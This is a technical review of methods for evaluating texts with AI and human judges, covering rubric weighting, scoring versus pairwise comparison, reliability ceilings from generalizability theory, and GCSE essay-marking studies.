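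Errors of this kind are common. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers so that each broke exactly one criterion. Two AI judges flagged that criterion and no others in 27% and 34% of cases. The test is strict, since one false alarm counts as a failure. Rezaei and colleagues found that AI judges were worse at telling met criteria from unmet ones on expert prompts than on general prompts.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's "reward gain" as the difference between a judge's average score for texts that meet the criterion and its average score for texts that don't. The criterion's effective coefficient is its nominal weight times this gain. The scores were based on how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the judge's answer, rather than on yes-or-no verdicts. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard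 deviation of about 9, so equally weighted criteria often had very unequal effects.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the ordering less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of groups of texts that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Rescaling magnifies errors on the criteria that the judge finds hardest. If meeting a criterion raises the score by 2 on average and the typical error is also 2, dividing by the gain leaves an error as large as the difference between meeting the criterion and missing it. An imbalance in gain can therefore be useful when it gives less influence to unreliable verdicts.

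The paper's remedy limits extreme scores and leaves the rest unchanged. It raised the share to 77.22%, while replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B raised it to 84.89% without any change to the scoring. These tests defined the true order by the number of criteria each text met, so the results measure how well the scores recover that count, not whether the count matches the quality of the text.

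### Do better weights produce a better order?

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang and colleagues set weights by comparing criteria instead of texts. GPT-4.1 compares two criteria at a time, presented in both orders, and picks the one that matters more for the prompt. If it picks the same one both times, that criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Otherwise the two should get equal weights. The principal eigenvector of the table of these ratios then gives a single set of weights. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model repeats them.

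In the capital of France example, if correctness weighs three times as much as each of the two minor criteria, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If correctness weighs only twice as much, the two answers tie. With five minor criteria, a wrong answer that meets them all would win even if correctness weighs three times as much as each. Knowing which criterion matters more therefore isn't enough to determine how much weight it should have.

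Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks of answer pairs with a known preference, using the same criteria and verdicts throughout. Compared with equal weights, the method raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, for example from 77.1% to 79.5% on RubricBench. Asking GPT-4.1 directly for numerical weights changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. They chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the method's results. But the method beat its best rival on average across four of the benchmarks with every multiple of 2 or more that they tested.

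Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, base the weights on how sure the judge is, using a statistical technique called conformal calibration. The judge answers each question in six different wordings, and the majority decides the verdict. The researchers measure the gap between the share of "yes" answers and the verdict, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. They then compare this gap with the judge's errors on about 2,000 earlier verdicts whose correct answers are known:

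weight = (1 + number of earlier errors at least as large as the gap) / (1 + number of earlier verdicts).

If all six answers agree, the gap is 0 and the weight is 1. If they split 4 to 2, the gap is 1/3. If only 10% of the earlier errors are that large, the weight is about 0.1. A final step scales each text's weights to add up to 1.

This method beat equal weights for all three AI judges on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Part of the gain came from the extra answers, not the weights. In the case with the largest gain, majority verdicts with equal weights raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, and adding the new weights raised it to 75.9%.

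However, weighting criteria by the judge's confidence can shift weight from what matters to what is easy to check, because judges are often surest about format and least sure about tone or helpfulness. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an anxious user asks for interview advice, and the judge wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone. The curt answer then wins by 4 criteria to 3. Ignoring the tone verdict would remove the error but leave a tie at 3 criteria each, when the warmer answer should win. The weights also depend on the verdicts about each text, so two answers to the same prompt may be scored with different weights.

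Fan and colleagues tested the importance weights supplied with a dataset and found no consistent benefit. Compared with equal weights, the supplied weights lowered the share of fully correct rankings in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. But this was an unfair test of the weights, because the true order gave every criterion equal value.

The more serious challenge comes from Qian and colleagues, who reported in October 2026 that the method of combining verdicts made little difference. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared four methods with two AI judges:

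| Method of combining verdicts | Accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Combined through a tree of criteria | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Weighted sum, adjusted for correlated criteria | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, adjusted for correlated criteria | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The starting weights probably explain much of the difference. Qian and colleagues' plain weighted sum already used importance scores from 1 to 5, which an AI model had given each criterion, so they never tested equal weights. Yang and colleagues started from equal weights. In their tests, the same adjustment for correlated criteria gained 0.9 to 2.7 points, and a method that sorted criteria into a few levels of importance gained 0.1 to 2.6. Rough importance weights may capture most of the available benefit.

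The quality of the criteria may matter too. Qian and colleagues used benchmarks whose expert criteria each cover a single point, so new weights have less overlap to correct. They also only rearranged existing verdicts, whereas Pan and colleagues collected five extra answers for each one.

Pan and colleagues' own results support the view that criteria matter more than weights. On RubricBench, with Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge and equal weights, replacing human-checked criteria with AI-written ones cut accuracy from 79.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The new weights raised that 53.8% only to 55.1%. On ResearchQA, the same replacement lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, so the size of the drop depends on the task. An evaluator with limited time should check the criteria first, then make sure the vital ones outweigh the minor ones combined, and only then consider more elaborate weights.

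### Criteria drawn from pairs

Comparing two texts can reveal criteria that nobody thought to include in the rubric. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, even though one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The difference is obvious when the answers are side by side.

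OnlineRubrics adds criteria to a rubric while an AI model is in training. For each prompt, it pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. Eight pairs yield about eight new criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with several kinds of rubric and measured how often its answers won on AlpacaEval:

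| Training rubric | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from pairs (two versions) | 54.0% and 55.0% | 31.5% and 30.4% |

Criteria drawn from pairs did better than criteria drawn from single answers, but the adjusted figures suggest that much of the apparent gain came from longer answers. On the original human-written criteria, the trained models scored almost the same with either approach, at 62.7% and 63.2% for pairs and 62.9% for single answers. The experiments also measure the effect on training, which is only indirect evidence that the new rubrics rank texts more accurately.

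The method can't produce a criterion for a merit that both answers lack. If neither gives the tenant the deadline, comparing them won't reveal that the rubric should require it, and o3-mini is instructed not to add criteria from its own knowledge. Experts still need to supply criteria for merits that no sampled answer has.

### Comparing texts on each criterion

The *Open Rubric System* goes further and uses comparison for the verdicts as well. Its AI judge first lists the important differences between two answers, then chooses criteria and weights that fit those differences. For each criterion, it gives a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). The overall result is

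Σ w × v / Σ w.

Suppose two answers both give the deadline, but only the first explains how to count the days. A yes-or-no criterion about the deadline would score them equally. If each criterion instead compares the two answers, the first might get +1 on the deadline criterion, which has weight 3, and −1 on style, which has weight 1, because its writing is dense. The first answer then wins with a weighted average of (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5.

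With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this approach of listing the answers' differences before comparing them picked the preferred answer in 89.4% of cases on average across four benchmarks. Scoring each answer separately under the same general principles reached 86.1%, and comparing the answers without first listing their differences reached 87.5%. The advantage over separate scoring was 6.1 points on a set of subjective Chinese-language preferences but only 0.7 on JudgeBench, which focuses on difficult reasoning. Comparison seems to help most where quality is a matter of degree. The subjective labels may also favour comparison, because they record choices between two answers.

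Choosing new criteria for every pair makes it harder to rank more than two texts. In the first tenancy table, A was more accurate than B, B was more accurate than C, and C was clearer than A. A judge who gives accuracy the most weight in the first two comparisons and clarity in the third will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if every verdict is correct.

Fixing the criteria and weights for each prompt prevents this particular problem. But if the verdicts record only which answer is better on each criterion, combining them can still produce the same majority cycles as combining votes. The verdicts also need to reflect the size of each difference consistently from pair to pair.

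During training, the *Open Rubric System* avoids cycles by comparing every answer with one randomly chosen answer from the same group. This takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but the resulting order can depend on the chosen answer, just as AlpacaEval's rankings depend on its baseline.

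## Which method needs fewer judgments?

Scores carry more information than votes for the better text, because they also indicate how much better it is. But votes may contain less noise, because a judge who sees both texts doesn't have to remember what an 8 out of 10 looks like. Comparison needs fewer judgments only if it removes enough noise to make up for the information it loses.

### The break-even point

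Suppose text A is better than text B by a small amount, δ. Each judge reads both texts and either scores them or votes. The difference between a judge's two scores is δ plus normally distributed noise with variance r². After n judges, the average difference has a standard deviation of r/√n, so

signal-to-noise ratio for scores = δ√n / r.

If the noise in a comparison has variance v², Thurstone's model gives A a Φ(δ/v) chance of winning a judge's vote, which is about 0.5 + δ/(v√(2π)) when δ is small. The share of votes for A has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). Dividing A's expected lead over 50% by this gives

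signal-to-noise ratio for votes = (δ√n / v) × √(2/π).

The number of judgments needed for a given risk of error is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. If r and v are equal, voting takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many judgments as scoring. For example, if δ is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation under both methods, reducing the risk of a wrong order to 5% takes about 68 pairs of scores or 105 votes. The two methods need the same number of judgments when v² is 2/π, or about 64%, of r².

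With a single judge and equal noise, a vote and a pair of scores identify the better text equally often. Votes lose information when judgments are combined, because an average of scores gives a large lead more weight than a narrow one, while a tally of votes counts them the same. That extra weight is harmful if large leads are often mistakes. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme errors than a normal distribution, votes with equal noise would need only half as many judgments as scores.

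The threshold also depends on what counts as one judgment. The calculation above compares one vote with two scores. In a large pool with evenly spread pairs, the 64% threshold also applies when comparing one vote with one score, because each vote helps to place two texts. If reading takes most of a judge's time, the threshold for a large pool falls to about 32%, because a judge has to read two texts to cast a vote but only one to give a score.

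Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, analysed the same trade-off for any number of texts, and Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the theory. They calculated the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve. For n scores with noise variance σc², spread evenly over d texts, the average squared error per text is σc² × d/n. For n votes with noise variance σ², spread evenly over all pairs, the error lies between two multiples of σ² × d/n.

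Those multiples depend on the noise and the range of quality, but not on n or d. Once there are enough judgments for the theory to apply, which method is better depends only on the noise in each kind of judgment, not on the number of judgments or texts.

The bounds are too loose to locate the break-even point. Even in the most favourable case, the 2014 multiples are 0.0002 and 80. For close texts in a large pool, the normal-noise calculation gives a true multiple near π/4, or 0.79. Because the difference between two scores has a variance of 2σc², this gives the 64% threshold again. Shah and colleagues advise evaluators to measure the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

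### Are votes less noisy in practice?

Shah and colleagues tested whether people compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. If they do, votes can't be better than scores, since anyone with two scores can work out which is higher. The researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items, then turned the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

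Five of the tasks had correct answers. The last column below converts the error rates into a noise ratio, on the rough assumption that every pair in a task was equally hard and the noise was normal:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Noise variance of votes relative to score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 43% |
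| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 64% |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 72% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 78% |

Comparison votes were less noisy than scores on all five tasks, but they were clearly below the 64% threshold on only two. For the two tasks without correct answers, the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. Workers disagreed less when comparing than when scoring the relevance of search results (31% against 35%), but slightly more on product taglines (44% against 42%), the task closest to judging writing. Comparing also took workers only about 44% to 73% as long as scoring.

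The researchers then combined the answers of five workers per method on three tasks. On spelling, where the noise ratio is at the threshold, the squared errors were almost equal, at 0.358 for votes and 0.350 for scores. On piano notes, votes had a lower error than scores (0.444 versus 0.508). Votes also ordered the items better on both tasks, with a Kendall's tau of 0.277 versus 0.129 on spelling and 0.513 versus 0.304 on piano notes.

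The result for distances favours votes even more strongly, with a tau of 0.547 for votes and 0.085 for scores, but it is hard to trust. A tau of 0.085 means the combined scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order, although individual workers' scores were right 80% of the time. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages. However, the 2014 paper gave the error rate for scoring distances as 46%, and the 2015 paper changed it to 20% without changing the combined result.

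AI judges can be far noisier when they score texts than when they compare them. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, then had the AI model Qwen3-14B score and compare them. They estimated the noise's standard deviation at 35.65 points for the difference between two scores and 7.85 for a comparison. They prefer comparison whenever its noise is smaller, but this ignores the information lost by recording only which text is better, not by how much. To make up for that loss, the standard deviation for a comparison must be below about 80% of the one for scoring. Here it is 22%, so comparison passes either test.

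The estimates are unreliable. When the experts' rating rose by one point, the AI judge's score rose by only 0.028 on average, and the scoring noise is calculated by dividing by that number, so a small change in it would greatly change the result. The judge also compared texts poorly, picking the better one in 55.1% of comparisons when the experts' ratings differed by one point and in 56.2% when they differed by four, although the second figure comes from only 53 pairs. The experiment shows that this judge's scores were almost useless, but it doesn't show that comparison generally reduces noise by a factor of 4.5.

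Zhao and colleagues also argue that reducing the ranking error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons but 1/ε² scores. The faster rate normally requires labels that some rule can predict without error, which is unrealistic for a judge that is right 55% of the time. In the noisy model of Shah and colleagues, both methods improve at the same rate.

When a judge uses only a few numbers, its scores carry less information than the break-even calculation assumes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and also compared 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of the pairs, both answers got the same score although one was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate.

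In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers. The models often picked a winner even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices make judges look certain when there is little real difference between the answers. But the same pattern would appear if comparison detected differences that the scores missed. The GPT-5 experiment, which had a reference standard, supports that second explanation for its own data. Without a reference standard, an evaluator can't tell which explanation is right.

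If a program can measure quality precisely, turning its measurements into pairwise votes only discards information. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared averages of automatic metrics with Bradley–Terry rankings on three datasets. They concluded that averages generally need less data when the measure is well defined, and that comparisons need more when ties are common. On a task of labelling toxic comments, rounding the systems' outputs to yes or no made 88% of comparisons ties. On a text-generation task, the pairwise ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the average-based one when half the comparisons were ties. The study used no judges, so it measures only the effect of discarding information and can't show whether comparison makes a judge less noisy.

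### Separating the sources of error

So far, every judgment has contributed independent noise, so more judgments always help. When one AI judge scores several systems on many prompts, some of its errors repeat from prompt to prompt. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each source of error separately. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* used it to separate differences between raters from differences between writing tasks. For systems, the model is

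score = overall average + system + prompt + judge + system×prompt + system×judge + prompt×judge + remainder.

The first three terms after the average represent how good the system is, how easy the prompt is and how lenient the judge is. The terms with a × are interactions. A system×prompt effect arises when a system is unusually good at certain prompts, and a system×judge effect arises when a judge particularly favors a certain system. The remainder combines the three-way interaction with the noise between repeated runs.

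If every judge scores every system on every prompt, only the terms that involve the system affect the order. With P prompts, J judges and R runs of each judgment, the error variance in a system's average is

σδ² = σsp²/P + σsj²/J + σspj²/(P × J) + σe²/(P × J × R),

where σsp² is the variance of the system×prompt effects, σsj² that of the system×judge effects, σspj² that of the three-way interaction and σe² that of the run-to-run noise. If σs² is the variance of true differences between systems, then

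reliability = σs² / (σs² + σδ²).

Adding prompts shrinks every error term except σsj²/J. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability therefore approaches

σs² / (σs² + σsj²).

A judge who likes long answers will favour a wordy system on prompt after prompt. This preference biases that judge's results, but it becomes noise when the evaluator averages over judges with different preferences.

Suppose σs² is 0.6 and σsj² is 0.4. With unlimited prompts, one judge reaches a reliability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.60. Two judges reach 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, and three reach 0.6/(0.6 + 0.133), or 0.82. Preferences that all the judges share don't count as error in this formula, so adding judges doesn't remove them.

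Repeating the same judgment reduces only the last error term, run-to-run noise. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Repeats help settle a single close pair, but for ranking systems it is usually better to use the call on a new prompt, which reduces run-to-run noise just as much and also reduces the system×prompt error.

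### How high is the ceiling for AI judges?

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these variances from about 350,000 AI judgments. Forty-two systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) answered prompts from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A slightly different panel of systems answered a fourth set of prompts, which Anand had selected because they separated systems well. Nine AI judges scored each answer three times from 0 to 5, using one generic rubric for overall quality.

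Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a second copy of another judge served by a different provider. Anand therefore treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel. The table shows the single-judge ceiling for each panel and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, a common standard, with 30 prompts and three runs:

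| Prompts | Ceiling, nine-judge panel | Ceiling, six-judge panel (95% interval) | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Judges needed, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 (0.68–0.87) | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 (0.71–0.90) | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 (0.86–0.95) | 2 | 1 |
| Selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 (0.89–0.95) | 2 | 1 |

None of the four ceilings reaches 0.8 with the nine-judge panel, but three do with the six current models. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which judges the evaluator might have used instead. The six models come from only two families, so a wider choice of judges could lower the ceilings again. The Arena-Hard estimates are also less certain because they are based on 17 prompts.

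The need for 25 judges on MT-Bench mostly reflects the small number of prompts rather than disagreement between judges. In Anand's data, σs² is 0.044 and σsp² is 0.286, so with 30 prompts even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.044/(0.044 + 0.286/30), or 0.82. With MT-Bench's full 80 prompts, the same variances imply that about five judges would be enough. Adding prompts can greatly reduce the number of judges needed, though it can't raise the maximum reachable with one judge.

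The best plan therefore uses more prompts and more judges as the number of calls grows. For MT-Bench, Anand calculates that 120 calls are best divided among 30 prompts and 4 judges, and 1,080 calls among 108 prompts and 10 judges. Running each judge once per prompt was best at every budget.

The number of judges needed also depends on the scoring instructions. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own template, its 1–10 scale, and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and 8 judges common to both tests, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4% and the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3. Results from the generic rubric are therefore a poor guide to what scoring can achieve. The template, scale and reference answers all changed together, so the test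 can't show which helped most.

Under MT-Bench's own instructions, one judge needs 77 prompts to reach a reliability of 0.75, and two judges need 30. Reaching 0.78 takes either one judge with 209 prompts or three judges with 30. One judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of prompts.

Choosing prompts that separate systems can also raise reliability. The prompts Anand selected had about ten times as much variance between systems as MT-Bench's. But such prompts may not represent what users ask, so selecting them can make the ranking more repeatable while moving it away from the intended one.

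### The ceiling for votes

Anand also had four AI judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 prompts for the combined analysis. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. One judge with 24 prompts reached a reliability of 0.93.

Part of this success came from the wide range of systems, whose win rates against the baseline ran from 10% to 87%, because systems that differ greatly are easy to rank consistently. When Anand left out the oldest models, the ceiling was still 0.954 with the system shown first and 0.974 with the baseline shown first.

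Anand attributes the low ceiling to scoring against a generic rubric rather than to AI judging in general. The evidence supports this, but less strongly than it appears to. Anand notes that even the lower ends of the pairwise intervals, 0.934 for the full set and 0.824 for the newer models, are above every ceiling for scores. That holds for the nine-judge panel, but with the six current models, scores reach 0.829, 0.918 and 0.929, all above 0.824. The pairwise test also used fewer systems and judges than the scoring tests, so the format wasn't the only difference.

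In Han and Kim's study of votes on Chatbot Arena prompts, however, the five AI judges treated some companies' systems very differently, even though they also saw each pair in both orders. Relative to the human votes, GPT-6 Luna gave Anthropic's systems 0.245 more wins per comparison, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave them 0.110 fewer, a gap of about 35 percentage points. In Anand's test, the typical system×judge effect was only about 3 points. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of the gap, but pairwise voting doesn't guarantee that judges will agree.

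In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Flash-Lite by reproducing the human result on 22 of 23 pairs of systems. It needed only 25 verdicts per pair, though each verdict combined two calls, one for each order of the texts. On 8 of the pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to give that result reliably. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the human result on 8 pairs at every sample size tested. Choosing the right judge saved more votes than changing the sample size could, but identifying that judge required human votes.

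Pairwise voting also introduces position bias. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out but doubles the number of calls.

Always showing the new system first wouldn't solve the problem, because the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that variation is probably sampling error, since each system answered only about 20 prompts. But even the average advantage was larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 win-rate comparisons that Anand collected from published papers.

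### Agreement is not accuracy

All of these ceilings measure reliability, not validity. Anand compared reliability with validity on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. Going from one AI judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau with the average ranking of three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving over the last four steps. The panel found 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% expected from guessing.

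Human judges have a ceiling too. On the same summaries, the rater×system variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems for experts and 0.67 times for crowdworkers, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 times for AI judges. These figures imply single-judge ceilings of about 0.75 for experts, 0.60 for crowdworkers and 0.88 to 0.93 for AI judges. Replacing the AI judges with the same number of experts would make the ranking less repeatable, though quite possibly more valid.

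### How small a difference can a benchmark detect?

Reliability depends on how varied the systems are. To decide whether one system is better than another, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap could arise from error alone. Anand calculates the minimum detectable difference as

1.96 × √(2σδ²),

where the 2 is there because both systems' averages contain error. For MT-Bench with 30 prompts, one judge and one run, σδ² is about 0.051, so the minimum is 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale. This is the point at which an observed gap becomes statistically significant. A true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, so a study that needs to detect it dependably requires more data.

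With the nine-judge panel, the minimum at 30 prompts ranged from 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the selected prompts. Even with unlimited prompts, it would range from 0.40 to 1.09. Resampling the prompts and recalculating the averages is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but it ignores disagreement between judges. In Anand's data, this made the margin of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

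Many published improvements are smaller than these minimums. Anand converted 60 published improvements to the 0–5 scale and found a median of 0.28 points. All 17 from MT-Bench were below 0.54, the minimum for that benchmark's full 80 prompts.

The improvements may still be real. The minimum comes from the generic rubric and the panel that included weak judges. It also applies only to claims meant to hold for other judges, and a paper may claim only that one particular judge prefers the new system. Many papers compare two versions of the same model, which probably share most of the traits that judges like or dislike. The two versions' system×judge effects would then partly cancel, and the true minimum would be lower.

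Rankings of systems that are close in quality are still unreliable. Among Anand's ten best systems, adjacent systems differed by only about 0.01 points on average. A single judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges did only slightly better.

Pairwise voting doesn't remove this limit, despite its ceiling of 0.986. With one judge comparing each pair in both orders, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 percentage points at 30 prompts and 9.8 at AlpacaEval 2's full 805. Of the 53 published win-rate improvements, 37 were smaller than the minimum detectable difference for one judge at the benchmarks' full size.

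Anand attributes this to small effects and a limited number of prompts, not to the ceiling. But Anand's estimate of σsj² for votes, 0.0011, implies a minimum of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. The minimum at 805 prompts is 9.8 points, so disagreement between judges accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a second judge lowers the minimum to 7.1 points, which is lower than extra prompts alone could bring it.

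## Does comparison still win on essays when both methods get equal effort?

The most direct tests of the two methods at equal effort used human judges and school essays. In several studies, examiners applied both methods to comparable essays, and researchers recorded or estimated the judging time. The researchers also had an outside measure of quality, usually the same students' marks on other work. Even perfect judging would not correlate perfectly with those marks, because students do better on some tasks than on others. The correlations are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for showing how accurate either one is.

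### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays, averaging about 500 words, from GCSE English Language, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. Seventeen examiners marked every essay out of 40 using a mark scheme. Another sixteen compared random pairs, and another eighteen compared pairs that software chose adaptively to match essays that seemed close in quality.

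The random comparisons predicted the students' other results better than a single examiner's marks did. But each essay took part in about 13 comparisons, so the extra judgments could have explained the difference. To test this, Benton and Gallacher kept the same pairs of essays but replaced each judge's decision with one based on the marks. For example, if the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, the winner became whichever essay the first marker had given the higher mark. They broke ties at random, then fitted the same statistical model to the results.

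The rebuilt comparisons are the decisive test because they use the same pairs, number of judgments and model as the real comparisons. The only difference is whether people chose between two essays or marked each one separately. If seeing two essays together made people better judges, the real comparisons should have predicted the other results better than the rebuilt ones did.

| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English Literature exam results |
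|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, standardised | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two marks, standardised | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Random comparisons | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive comparisons | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The rebuilt comparisons did slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. The first column of correlations covers 128 students and the second covers 121, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either method. The judges who made the real comparisons had marked this exam paper before and the markers had not, which should have helped the real comparisons. The result supports Benton and Gallacher's view that comparison is a form of multiple marking. Standardising each marker's scores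 was enough to remove all of the adaptive method's lead over single marking and between a third and a half of the random method's lead.

The table also shows how much information is lost when marks are converted into wins and losses. The rebuilt comparisons drew on about 13 marks per essay but predicted no better than the average of two standardised marks. An evaluator who already has several scores for each text should probably correct them for marker severity and average them rather than convert them into comparisons.

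Comparison's main advantage was the speed of each judgment. A comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, while marking one essay took an estimated 7 minutes, so comparison was four times as fast per essay judged. But it needed many more judgments, so the random comparisons took slightly longer overall than triple marking would have, and they predicted about as well as double marking.

The marking time is the least reliable figure in that calculation. Markers chose from broad time bands in a questionnaire, and Benton and Gallacher estimated from their answers that marking two exam questions took about 11 minutes. They divided that time between the questions in proportion to the marks available. The essay carried 40 of the 54 marks, which gives about 8 minutes, not 7. Even at 8 minutes, double marking would take 16 minutes, well below the 23.5 for comparison.

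The two methods seemed to reward the same qualities. Scores from random comparisons correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. Noise in the comparisons would have limited that figure to about 0.85 even if the average marks had been perfectly reliable. Comparison was also no more likely than the principal examiner to favour long essays.

### Quick marks instead of careful ones

If comparison gains mainly from collecting many quick judgments, collecting many quick scores should work too. Walland and Benton tested this with what they call levels-only marking. Examiners gave each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. Unlike in ordinary marking, they didn't decide where the essay fell within each level.

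The researchers divided 450 handwritten essays from a 2019 exam into three sets of 150 with the same distribution of marks. Fifteen experienced GCSE examiners compared pairs of essays from one set, gave only levels to the essays in another, and ranked those in the third in packs of ten. Ten of the fifteen did the levels-only marking. As an outside measure, the researchers used an essay that the same students had written for a different English exam.

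Walland and Benton also calculated how well each method would have done with fewer judgments, averaging over 100 random selections. The minutes per essay in this table follow from their recorded times of 3.65 minutes per pair, 3.13 per levels-only mark and 30.58 per pack, and their estimate of 8.92 per ordinary mark:

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
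|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 8.9 | Not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only marking | 5 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 7.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 6 | 11.0 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 18.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 18.67 | 34.1 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
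| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 | 22.9 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Pairwise judgment reached a correlation of 0.74 with about 19 comparisons per essay. Five levels-only marks per essay reached 0.73 in less than half the time. One ordinary mark takes 9 minutes. In roughly that time, examiners could instead give an essay three levels-only marks, for a correlation of 0.71, or judge it in about five comparisons, for a correlation between 0.61 and 0.66.

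Three or more levels-only marks and the full set of comparisons each predicted the other essay significantly better than one ordinary mark did. The differences between levels-only marking, comparison and ranking were not statistically significant, but each method was used on different essays, which made real differences harder to detect. Ranking may be better than it looks, because its set was less predictable. Ordinary marks had a correlation of 0.60 with the other essay in that set, compared with 0.64 in the comparison set.

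Walland and Benton used separate sets of essays because examiners might have worked faster on essays they had already read. This makes the study's evidence on time stronger than its evidence on prediction. It supports the claim that levels-only marking did as well as comparison in much less time, but not the claim that it produced a better ranking.

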